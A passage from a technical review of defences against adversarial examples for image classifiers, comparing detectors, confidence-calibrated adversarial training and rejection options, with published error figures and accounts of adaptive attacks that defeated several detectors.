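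Yun and colleagues detect attacks by looking for disagreement between layers. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. The reconstruction errors are similar across layers for clean images, but an attack often produces one or two large errors. For a second score, they apply slight learned transformations to the image and compare the change in the output with the change in the features. The idea came from comparing clean images with altered copies. Some layer amplified the change beyond its normal range in 87.5% of attacked copies, but in only 3.6% of copies with harmless crops, flips or noise.

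Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, detect attacks by comparing a picture's neighbours among the classifier's features with its neighbours among rounded pictures. To round a picture, they turn each pixel value into a whole number and then into a neighbouring prime, up or down according to a secret bit for that pixel. For example, 0.38 becomes 38 and then 37 or 41. The detector measures how differently the two neighbourhoods are laid out. An attack should move the picture to another class in the features while hardly moving it among the rounded pictures.

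Batch tests evaluate many inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a window of recent queries with a reference set of clean images, using two statistics that measure how widely the features spread and how they respond to random noise. To set the threshold, the test shuffles the two sets together many times and records how large a difference arises by chance. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean windows if clean queries resemble the reference set. An alarm applies to the whole window, so the test cannot identify which image to refuse.

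Finally, a defender can train a network to tell clean images from attacked ones or, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far do, to check the classifier's answer.

### Transfer from one attack to another

A detector trained on attacked images could learn patterns specific to one attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, try to avoid this by starting from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained on 400 million captioned images. They train a small layer added to the image encoder, along with the text prompts for "clean" and "adversarial".

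This detector was trained on face photographs attacked with only the fast gradient sign method, then tested on seven other attacks. It classified 98.4% to 99.9% of test images correctly for six of them. For the seventh, TIPIM, which hides faces from recognition systems, accuracy was 94.5%. Macro-F1, which weights the clean and attacked classes equally, fell to 84.4% on TIPIM, so accuracy understates the drop in performance.

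All eight attacks use the gradient, and most are variants of the fast gradient sign method. They differ more in how they search for a perturbation than in which perturbations they allow. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer between similar algorithms, but it provides little evidence about attacks that use borders, patches or rotations.

Detectors can fail to transfer even between similar attack algorithms. Yun and colleagues report the AUC of older detectors trained with and without the test attack. These detectors include LID and the latent neighbourhood graph, which links an input to its nearest reference images.

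| Detector and dataset | Test attack | AUC, attack in training | AUC, attack left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, CIFAR-10 | Square | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| LID, ImageNet | FGSM | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| LID, ImageNet | PGD | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Neighbourhood graph, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Neighbourhood graph, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Neighbourhood graph, ImageNet | PGD | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Leaving out one algorithm reduced a nearly perfect detector to an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, even though these are also L∞ attacks.

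Kaul and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks. On CIFAR-10, their prime-rounding detector told clean from attacked images with an accuracy of 97.9% for AutoAttack, 98.0% for patches, 96.8% for rotations and shifts, and 85.7% for blurring. The Mahalanobis detector scored 68.9%, 86.4%, 78.1% and 49.8% on the same attacks. The prime-rounding detector does worst on blurring because blurring distorts both views of the picture in similar ways.

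Detectors fitted only to clean images have no training attack to overfit to. The layer-disagreement detector reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on each of five attacks on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues' batch test flagged every window of ten PGD images at a budget of 4/255, whereas an earlier test based on average features flagged 29%.

In all of these transfer tests, the attacker targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested only this kind of attacker. The other three groups also tested other kinds, and in some cases the results were much less favourable.

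### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They set no perturbation budget. Their attack looks for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

Here Z denotes the logits, κ sets the margin by which the wrong label's logit must exceed the others, and a search over c balances the two goals. A useful detector should force the attacker to make much larger changes. Without a detector, the average distance on MNIST was 2.05.

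| Detector | Attacker ignores it | Attacker targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label, MNIST | catches 98.5% | always succeeds, distance 2.26 |
| Separate detector network, MNIST | catches 98% | always succeeds, distance 2.31 |
| Detector network on a hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of pixels | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | fails |
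| Classifier limited to the main components, MNIST | – | easier to attack than an ordinary CNN |
| Principal components of hidden layers, MNIST | catches 62%, with 37% false alarms | – |
| Batch test on average features | misses 100 attacked MNIST images | – |
| Density of features, MNIST | works | distance 3.81 |
| Random dropout, MNIST | catches 75% | succeeds on 98%, distance 3.68 |
| Blurring before classification, MNIST | corrects 80% | distance does not increase |

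Several detectors failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. The hidden-layer detector had caught 99% of images from simpler attacks, so its original tests had mostly measured how weak those attacks were.

For the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an additional label. Its logit is

$$G(x)_{N+1}=(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

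where $Z_F$ holds the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ is the detector's output, positive for suspicious inputs. If the classifier's top logit is 8 and the detector's output is 0.5, the additional label gets 12 and wins. With a detector output of −0.5 it gets 4 and loses. An ordinary attack on this merged classifier then has to fool both parts at once. Blurring was even easier to handle, since averaging neighbouring pixels is just another convolutional layer at the front of the network.

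The detector based on principal components relied on a property of MNIST rather than a general sign of an attack. Principal component analysis describes images as sums of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between images each one explains. The last patterns contributed unusual amounts to attacked digits because they consist mainly of border pixels, and the attacks had slightly brightened these pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared there. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by leaving those patterns unchanged.

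The density detector compared an input's last-layer features with those of training images that had the label the network gave the input, much as deep neural rejection does. It worked on MNIST. But in 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the attacked image looked more typical of its new label than the original image did of its own label. This undermines the assumption behind the whole approach that an attacked image must look odd somewhere.

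The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It runs the network 30 times with random units switched off and refuses an input if the answers vary too much. The merged-classifier attack failed here, with 60% of attacked images still detected. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to their objective, in which the uncertainty score depends on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no value of c balanced it well. They then fixed a sample of networks with random units switched off and searched for a change to the image that gave the same wrong label in all of them. This agreement kept the uncertainty low, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

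Some of these detectors forced attackers to make larger changes. The distances of 3.81 and 3.68 on MNIST exceed the L2 budget of 3 that Stutz and colleagues use there, although an attacker who accepts any wrong label would need smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the average distance about fivefold, but only to 1.1, which is still imperceptible and well within the L2 budget of 2.

### Mahalanobis distance and LID under stronger attacks

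The two best-known detectors of 2018 appeared too late to be included in that study. Stutz and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, each set to reject 1% of clean images. The table gives the thresholded error, except in the last row, which gives the share of noise images accepted. The adversarially trained network was trained only against L∞ changes of up to 0.03 and also uses a confidence threshold.

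| Attack | Confidence threshold | Mahalanobis | LID | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 | 100.0% | 94.1% | 99.0% | 62.7% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 100.0% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| L2, 2 | 100.0% | 90.6% | 70.6% | 98.4% |
| L1, 24 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| L0, 10 | 84.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% | 74.4% |
| Repainted border | 96.7% | 70.0% | 66.1% | 78.7% |
| Noise with high confidence | 83.3% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 75.0% |

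Both detectors are nearly useless against the routine L∞ attack, but each has a lower error than the adversarially trained network under every attack outside L∞. Taken at face value, the lower half of the table supports the idea that detectors generalise better.

But Stutz and colleagues tested the detectors less rigorously than the adversarially trained network. They attacked the detectors with only their two versions of PGD, whereas they used the gradient-free attacks on the network as well. Neither version of PGD is designed to lower the Mahalanobis distance or the LID estimate, so these attacks were not fully adaptive.

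The L2 error figures are also too low, because the L2 budget allows every change that the L∞ budget allows. Under L2 attacks, LID's error should be close to 99% or higher, and the Mahalanobis detector's should be about 94% or more. With these corrections, the Mahalanobis detector leads adversarial training by a few points at most, and LID no longer leads it.

The L0 and border results have not been tested against an attacker who targets the detector. The noise result is more believable evidence that the detector is useful, because a noise image has no class to resemble. However, an attacker could start from noise and search for features close to a class average, and this test did not include that search.

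### Newer detectors against attackers who know them

Sotgiu and colleagues designed an attack on deep neural rejection. It lowers the score of the correct class and raises the highest score among the wrong ones, which moves the image away from the region where the system refuses. When the changes to the image were small, increasing them led to more refusals, because the attacked images landed far from all training examples. Larger changes moved the images among the training examples of another class, and the detector accepted them. Using three layers instead of one helped only slightly. The threshold refused 10% of clean images.

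Even this modest gain may be overstated. When Crecchi and colleagues attacked the same detector a year later, their search often got stuck inside the refusal region, where the gradient is close to zero. They had to compute gradients on a smoother copy of the detector to get out. The 2019 attack varied its step size to escape such regions but did not use a smoother copy.

The layer-disagreement detector missed more than three quarters of adaptive attacks when it refused 5% of clean images. With a stricter threshold, Yun and colleagues stopped 69% to 75% of these attacks, but the detector then refused half of all clean images. They also list results for five other detectors under Orthogonal-PGD, the attack that works toward one goal at a time. With a budget of 8/255 and 5% of clean images refused, the attack succeeded every time against four of them and 86% of the time against the fifth.

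The batch test held up better. Zhou and colleagues attacked it with a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic. The table shows how often the test flagged a window containing only attacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Statistic | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread of features | adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
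| Response to noise | ordinary PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Response to noise | adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both combined | adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread of features seemed to be the better of the two statistics until an attack targeted it. Combining the two statistics works much better than using either alone, perhaps because an attack that hides one sign makes the other more visible. The attack's search may also have worked poorly on the combined statistic, as the first attack on dropout did.

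An attacker can evade detection more easily by sending fewer attacks. When 20 of the 50 images in a window were ordinary PGD attacks, the combined test raised an alarm 90% of the time. With ten attacked images the alarm rate fell to 35%, and with none the false-alarm rate was 3.8%. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can hide one attacked image among 49 clean ones, and the chance of an alarm would then be close to the false-alarm rate.

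The prime-rounding detector still achieved 84% to 90% on three datasets against an attacker who knew everything except the secret bits and tried to make the two views of the picture agree. But those bits may not conceal much. If the rounding uses four decimal places, neighbouring primes are never more than 36 apart, so the unknown bit shifts a pixel by at most 0.0036. An attack budget of 8/255 is almost nine times as large. The attacker can therefore predict the rounded picture fairly well, and a stronger search might succeed considerably more often.

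Kaul and colleagues also offer a proof that attacks leave a detectable mismatch. For an attacked picture, the squared mismatch between the two neighbourhoods is at least

$$2\,\theta(1-\theta)\,(\gamma-D)_+^2$$

where γ is the gap between near and far neighbours in the features, θ is the share of far ones, D is the width of the neighbourhood among the rounded pictures, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The bound is positive only if γ exceeds D. Their estimate of γ from clean data subtracts a term that grows with the size of the attack, so for a large enough attack the guaranteed mismatch is zero. The theorem gives conditions under which detection works, but it does not stop an attacker from looking for a picture that violates them.

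### Why a long list of caught attacks proves little

Testing a detector against a fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on its robust error. The detector can reject every image those attacks produce even when its true robust error is 100%, and adding more attacks helps only if they produce different kinds of images.

Standard attacks are usually not designed to evade a detector. Methods that step by the sign of the gradient leave many pixel values exactly at the limit of the perturbation budget, a pattern that a detector can learn but an attacker doesn't need to produce. The black borders of MNIST images similarly gave detectors an accidental cue. These attacks are all designed to change the label, not to keep the features typical or the layers consistent, so even a set that mixes patches, rotations and L∞ noise contains no image chosen to look normal to the detector.

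This is why results on new attack families cannot settle whether a detector is robust. The layer-disagreement detector did well against every attack not designed to evade it, but failed against PGD that targeted its score. Targeting the detector mattered more than the attack's family. Tramèr instead compared the claims of 14 detector papers with what robust classifiers had achieved.

### Attackers with limited knowledge or few queries

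Real attackers may know less than the ones in these tests. Someone who uses a ready-made attack without knowing about the detector will often fail. The dropout detector caught 95% of such attacks on CIFAR-10. When Crecchi and colleagues tested such attacks on MNIST, large changes even made them less successful, because the pictures ended up far from every class and most detectors refused more of them.

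Hiding a detector's weights gives much less protection when its design is public. Carlini and Wagner let the attacker train a copy of the defence on separate data, attack the copy and send the results to the real system. Against the network with an extra "adversarial" label, this succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3 compared with 5.1 for an undefended network. Against the hidden-layer detector, 84% of attacks worked on the real system, rising to 98% when the attacker accepted 28% more distortion. Against the dropout detector, 90% worked, rising to 98% with 15% more distortion.

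Attackers who can only query the system may need hundreds or thousands of attempts per picture, and a detector that refuses most of those attempts gives them little information. A batch test could also detect this stream of queries, unless the attacker spreads it over many accounts or mixes in enough clean pictures. Zhou and colleagues present their test as a monitoring layer, where an alarm triggers other defences or a human inspection.

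Yun and colleagues found that a detector threshold set on clean images from one source can refuse far too many clean images from another. Resetting the threshold on clean images from the new source brought the false alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, so the defender needs new trusted images whenever the camera, the preprocessing or the users change.

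## Training a network to lose confidence under attack

The detectors added to ordinary networks mostly failed because their training never included an attacker who was trying to get past them. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz and colleagues used to train their confidence-calibrated networks, includes such an attacker at every training step. It searches for damaging changes much as adversarial training does, but it trains the network to label a very slightly changed picture with reduced confidence and to give every label the same probability when the change uses the full budget. An ordinary confidence threshold can then refuse the picture.

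CCAT therefore saves no computation compared with adversarial training. It changes only the training target, so that the network learns to give attacked inputs low confidence instead of the correct label. Comparing the two methods tests whether a network trained this way on one family of attacks handles other families better than an adversarially trained network does.

### The algorithm and its targets

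For each batch of 100 pictures, the trainer takes these steps:

1. Set half of the pictures aside as clean examples.
2. For each picture in the other half, run 40 steps of PGD within the L∞ budget to find the change δ that gives some wrong label the highest probability.
3. Measure the size of δ and turn it into a weight λ between 0 and 1.
4. Mix the correct label with an even spread over all labels, in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, to get the target for the attacked picture.
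5. Update the network so that its output moves towards these targets on the attacked half and towards the ordinary labels on the clean half.

The weight and the target are

$$\lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\Big(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\Big)\Big)^{\rho}\qquad\qquad \tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac1K$$

Here K is the number of labels, and onehot(y) is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the correct label's weight falls as the change to the picture grows. Label smoothing, an older technique, also mixes the correct label with an even spread over all labels, but it uses the same proportions for every picture.

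Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10. With ten classes, the targets are:

| Size of the change, as a share of the budget | λ | Target for the correct label | Target for each wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The correct label has almost disappeared from the training target halfway to the edge of the budget. At the usual 1% clean rejection rate, the confidence threshold was about 0.60 on SVHN and 0.40 on CIFAR-10. The target confidence drops below those thresholds at about 6% and 10% of the budget, or changes of 0.002 and 0.003 per pixel value. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A network that learned its targets perfectly would therefore refuse images with changes too small for such a file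 to record, including many images that an adversarially trained network easily labels correctly.

Stutz and colleagues also adversarially trained a network with CCAT's attack but the usual target labels, which helps separate the effects of the attack and the labels. Under one attack, this network's thresholded error on SVHN was 52.5%, compared with 54.9% for the usual training attack and 38.5% for CCAT. The new labels therefore mattered much more than the new attack on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 all three networks had errors between 60.9% and 63.0%.

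They also varied the exponent. With ρ = 1, the correct label fades linearly, and the error was 43.0% on SVHN and 72.4% on CIFAR-10. Raising ρ to 10 lowered the error to 38.5% and 63.0%. On SVHN, ρ = 6 gave an even lower error of 32.8%, but they kept 10 because it generalised better to attacks outside the training family. Those attacks therefore influenced the design, even though no training image came from them, so "unseen" is slightly too strong a word for them.

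### Why low confidence might extend past the budget

Stutz and colleagues plotted an adversarially trained network's output along the direction of an attack and often found a confident wrong label just beyond the attack budget. CCAT's target is already flat over the outer half of the budget, so a network only has to continue producing the same output past the edge to keep its confidence low there.

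The two kinds of network also behave differently on inputs that lie between classes. When an MNIST "2" was gradually blended into a "7", the adversarially trained network stayed confident throughout, even on blends that resembled neither digit. CCAT's confidence fell quickly and rose again only near the "7".

The same reasoning might apply to attacks under other norms. Turning one black pixel white, for instance, is an L∞ change more than thirty times the CIFAR-10 training budget. If the network's confidence stays low that far from the original image, it will reject the altered image without having been trained on L0 attacks.

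The loss does not enforce low confidence beyond the budget, because it only covers images within the budget. A theorem by Hein and colleagues also shows that low confidence cannot extend forever in ReLU networks. The defense therefore relies on high confidence returning only outside the range of valid pixel values, or at least where an attacker will not find it.

### A two-picture example of the gain in accuracy

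CCAT is also meant to recover some of the clean accuracy that is lost in adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues prove that it can do so in a problem with two pictures, each a single number. The picture 0 has label 2 and the picture ε has label 1, and an attacker can change either picture into the other.

Suppose 70% of the data are copies of the picture 0, with label 2, and the rest are copies of a second picture with a different label. Under adversarial training, the attacker can always move a picture to whichever of the two points the network does worse on. The network then does best by giving label 2 a probability of 70% at both points, which mislabels the other 30% of clean pictures. Attacking only half of each batch leads to the same solution.

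Under CCAT, the output at each point settles at the average of the targets that training presents there. At 0, clean pictures with label 2 have a weight of 0.7, and attacked copies of the other picture have a weight of 0.3 and an even target:

$$0.7\times1+0.3\times0.5=0.85$$

The network therefore gives label 2 a probability of 85% at 0. The same calculation at ε gives label 1 a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. Both clean pictures now get the correct label. In general, with p₀ for the share of pictures at 0, CCAT makes no clean errors if

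$$\lambda(\epsilon)<\min\Big(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\;\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\Big)$$

This always holds for the formula above, where λ(ε) = 0, as long as both pictures occur.

The proposition covers only errors on clean pictures, although Stutz and colleagues present the example as a case where CCAT achieves both accuracy and robustness. An attacker can still turn either picture into the other, and the network will then return the other picture's label. A threshold cannot prevent this without also refusing clean pictures.

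The accuracy gain appears on real data. Without a threshold, CCAT's clean error on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. On SVHN it was 2.9%, lower than adversarial training (3.4%) and ordinary training (3.6%).

### Results by attack family

In the main comparison, CCAT and its matched baseline use the same small network, and both are trained with half of each batch attacked by L∞ changes of up to 0.03. The TRADES network was also trained only on L∞ changes of that size. The multi-norm network was trained with multi-steepest descent on L∞, L2 and L1 changes, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12. Every network may refuse 1% of correctly classified clean pictures. The figures are thresholded errors in percent, except in the first row, which uses no threshold, and the noise row, which gives the share of noise images accepted.

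| Attack | SVHN, CCAT | SVHN, matched baseline | CIFAR-10, CCAT | CIFAR-10, matched baseline | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10, multi-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| L∞, 0.03 (seen) | 39.1 | 56.0 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 53.2 |
| L∞, 0.06 | 53.1 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 89.4 |
| L2, 2 | 29.0 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 98.4 | 70.9 | 88.5 |
| L1, 24 | 31.7 | 99.5 | 58.8 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 68.6 |
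| L0, 10 | 3.5 | 73.6 | 23.0 | 74.4 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| Repainted border | 3.7 | 33.6 | 66.1 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 82.6 |
| Noise with high confidence | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Worst unseen attack for each picture | 61.1 | 99.9 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 94.1 |

On SVHN, CCAT beats its baseline in every row, usually by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, it does worse than all three alternatives on the attack it was trained against, with an error 25 points higher than that of TRADES, but it has the lowest error under L2, L1 and L0 attacks. It beats the multi-norm network on L2 and L1, although that network was trained on smaller L2 and L1 changes.

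CCAT's protection on CIFAR-10 is far from complete. A repainted border fools it on two thirds of the pictures, only six percentage points less often than it fools TRADES. An attacker who can choose among the unseen attacks succeeds on nearly 95% of the pictures, mostly because of L∞ changes of 0.06. Without them, the worst-case error is 77.6% for CCAT and at least 93.5% for each of the other methods.

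CCAT rejected every image in the noise test, although it had never trained on noise. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, so the result covers only noise and images close to it. An attacker allowed to make larger changes might find images that receive higher confidence.

Network size complicates the comparison on CIFAR-10, because the TRADES network has more than ten times as many weights as CCAT's, and the multi-norm network has over twice as many. Only the comparison with the matched baseline isolates the effect of CCAT's targets. The L0 results suggest how much the size and the training recipe can matter. The matched baseline has an error of 74.4% and TRADES has 36.9%, although neither was trained on L0 attacks or trained to lower its confidence under attack. CCAT's lead on L0 attacks is about three quarters smaller against TRADES than against the matched baseline.

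### Corrupted pictures

Stutz and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 pictures damaged by blur, noise, weather effects and compression, with no attacker involved. CCAT's average error on the pictures it accepted was 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training and 16.2% for the matched baseline.

Part of this lead comes from CCAT refusing every picture with Gaussian noise or shot noise, the grain that a camera produces in low light. A network that accepts nothing scores an error of 0%. The adversarially trained network accepted such pictures and mislabelled about 15% of them. People with grainy cameras might well prefer those answers to none.

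The advantage extends beyond noise, though. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested CCAT on ten other corruptions, with thresholds that refuse 5% of correctly classified clean pictures. On the pictures it accepted, CCAT was more accurate than TRADES under all ten. In fog, for example, its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 63.5% for TRADES.

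### Signs that the first attacks fell short

Stutz and colleagues attacked CCAT much more thoroughly than most defences of the time were attacked, but their appendix contains warnings that the attacks were still too weak. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.06, gradient-free attacks produced an error of 87.4% on CCAT, while the gradient attack on its confidence produced only 72.6%. On the matched baseline, the gradient attack produced 92.1% and the gradient-free attacks 87.1%, so the reversal on CCAT is a sign of gradient masking.

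The errors on SVHN also grew suspiciously slowly as the L2 budget increased:

| L2 budget | CCAT | Matched baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| 1 | 21.7% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 28.3% | 99.4% |

This pattern would appear if low confidence really extended past the training budget. It would also appear if the attack's search failed where the network's output is nearly flat, and CCAT's targets train the network to produce such output. The table is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

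The L0 results come from even weaker attacks. Corner Search, the attack added for this norm, was the only gradient-free attack that did not aim for a confident wrong label.

### The re-test with a stronger attack

Chen and colleagues trained CCAT again with the original settings. They attacked it with the original gradient attack and with their own, which targets one wrong label at a time and tries three step sizes. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the largest step was ten times the original one. The original attack uses backtracking and may fail to cross a flat region that larger steps can jump over.

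The table gives the error with detection. The second column of results combines the new attack with AutoAttack, and the last two columns show adversarial training and TRADES, each with a confidence threshold.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | CCAT, original gradient attack | CCAT, stronger attacks | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (seen) | 11.5% | 16.8% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
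| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.7% | 24.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 (seen) | 35.9% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 47.1% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 37.7% | 94.5% | 88.2% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (seen) | 56.3% | 72.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 61.8% | 91.2% | 89.5% | 84.9% |

The largest change is on SVHN, where CCAT had looked best. Under the weaker attacks, doubling the L∞ budget raised its error by only two points, and larger L2 budgets had also barely raised it. The stronger attacks succeeded on almost every image. CCAT's apparent resistance to larger L∞ changes on SVHN was therefore mostly due to the weaker attacks failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

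On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a threshold now leads by 22 points on the seen attack. At double the budget, both networks fail on about nine in ten images, and the gap is too small to mean much.

MNIST is the exception. At a budget of 0.4, CCAT's error is 24.5%, whereas adversarial training and TRADES fail on every digit. CCAT therefore does protect beyond its training budget on MNIST, even against the stronger attacks. However, 0.4 is only a third larger than the training budget, while the tests on the other two datasets used double the training budget.

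### Comparing the two sets of figures

The re-test differs from the original evaluation in three ways besides the attack, so its figures need some care.

Its attack budgets on the colour datasets are about 5% larger, at 8/255 (0.0314) rather than 0.03.

Its looser threshold on those datasets, 5% instead of 1%, helps the defender. When Stutz and colleagues also tried 5%, CCAT's error on the seen attack fell from 39.1% to 36.5% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10.

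The error with detection also penalizes refused clean pictures more heavily than the thresholded error does. CCAT refused 9.1% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures in the re-test, so the choice of score can account for at most about nine percentage points on that dataset.

These differences don't affect the two CCAT columns in the table, which use the same budgets, thresholds and score. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attacks alone raised the error by 16 points on the seen attack and by 29 points at double the budget.

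The re-test also used a better adversarially trained baseline. Stutz and colleagues' network had an error of 59.9% on CIFAR-10, or 59.1% with the looser threshold, when they attacked every training picture instead of half. Chen and colleagues obtained 50.0% with a 20-layer network of the same design, despite a slightly larger budget and a stricter score. They trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Stutz and colleagues had left out. Some of CCAT's original advantage over adversarial training may therefore have come from comparing it with a weaker baseline.

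CCAT kept its gain in clean accuracy in the re-test on CIFAR-10. It correctly labelled 93.2% of the clean pictures it accepted, compared with 90.6% for adversarial training, and refused 9.1% of all clean pictures, compared with 13.0%.

### Refusing changes that are too small to matter

Neither score reflects the weakness that Chen and colleagues found on MNIST, where a change of 0.02 or less was enough to make CCAT refuse 99.3% of the digits. CCAT refuses them because its training lowers confidence far too much for such small changes. At a change of 0.02, about 7% of the training budget of 0.3, the target for the correct label is already 0.55, which is below the original paper's MNIST threshold of about 0.85.

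The colour datasets show the same behaviour. If refusing an image changed by up to 5% of the 8/255 budget (at most 0.0016 per pixel value) counts as an error, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 rises from 72.3% to 100%, while that of adversarial training rises from 50.0% to 50.1%. An attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from answering can therefore defeat CCAT with tiny changes to the image.

A smaller ρ would make the targets fade more slowly, which should reduce this problem. But it would also leave the network more confident on moderately perturbed inputs, and in the original experiments, errors on CIFAR-10 were higher with small values of ρ.

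### Were the L2, L1 and L0 results ever re-tested?

Chen and colleagues used only L∞ attacks, and the original paper's appendices break down the first set of attacks without adding a later check. Pang and colleagues ran an L2 test on CIFAR-10, but it is only weak evidence about the original result because their budget was 128/255 (about 0.5), a quarter of the original 2, and their attack tried only to change the label. With a confidence threshold, accuracy was 67.1% for CCAT, 69.1% for adversarial training and 67.9% for TRADES.

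Their accuracy is also hard to compare with the errors above, because it covers only the attacked pictures that a network accepts. A network can refuse most attacks, as intended, and still have mediocre accuracy. Suppose one network accepts 100 of 1,000 attacked pictures and labels 67 correctly, and another accepts 900 and labels 603 correctly. Both have an accuracy of 67%, but the first mislabels 33 pictures and the second mislabels 297.

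Their L∞ results do support the re-test, because the same kind of attack hurt CCAT most in both laboratories. Under ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255, CCAT's accuracy was 51.7% and TRADES's was 57.6%. The more damaging attack, which targeted each wrong label separately, cut CCAT's accuracy to 34.2% but TRADES's only to 53.7%.

The L∞ re-test also sets a lower bound on the L2 error. Changes of up to 8/255 per number always fit within the L2 budget of 2, so the re-trained CCAT networks must have L2 errors with detection of at least 72.3% on CIFAR-10 and 54.7% on SVHN. The original figures were 52.2% and 29.0%. CCAT may still resist L2 attacks better than its matched baseline, whose errors were 98.4% and 99.4%, but it is no longer clear that it beats TRADES, which had an L2 error of 70.9% on CIFAR-10.

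No such argument works for the other attack families, because a faint change to the whole image exceeds the L1 and L0 budgets and does not stay within a border. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues repeated the L1, L0, border or noise tests. The original error rates for these attacks, such as 31.7% for L1 and 3.5% for L0 on SVHN, are therefore lower bounds. They come from attacks that missed most of the errors on SVHN at double the L∞ budget.

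## Giving an adversarially trained network the option to refuse

CCAT trains a network to have low confidence on attacked pictures rather than to label them correctly. A defender can instead keep adversarial training unchanged and add a reject option, so that the network still labels some attacked pictures correctly and refuses some of the others.

### What a confidence threshold adds

The simplest way to combine adversarial training with refusal is to add a confidence threshold to the trained network. Chen and colleagues tested the same networks with and without the threshold to isolate its effect. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, it lowered the error with detection from 52.4% to 50.0% for standard adversarial training and from 51.3% to 50.0% for TRADES. It made no difference at double that budget, and on SVHN it lowered the error by about one point at the training budget. The improvement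 was large only on MNIST, where the error fell from 15.3% to 8.4% for standard adversarial training. The networks with a threshold also faced one more attack than those without, so the threshold may help slightly more than these figures show.

The feature-based detectors designed for ordinary networks do even worse here. Pang and colleagues added several to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones under L∞ attack. Plain confidence had an AUC of 0.77, LID had 0.66, and a Gaussian model of the features had 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Adversarially trained networks have much more irregular features than ordinary ones, which violates the statistical assumptions behind these detectors.

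Adversarial training also changes what the rejector should detect. An ordinary network mislabels nearly every attacked picture, so detecting attacks and detecting errors are the same task. An adversarially trained network labels more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and refusing them would discard correct answers. Pang and colleagues therefore argue that a rejector should detect wrong answers, whether or not an attacker caused them.

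### Training the classifier and the rejector together

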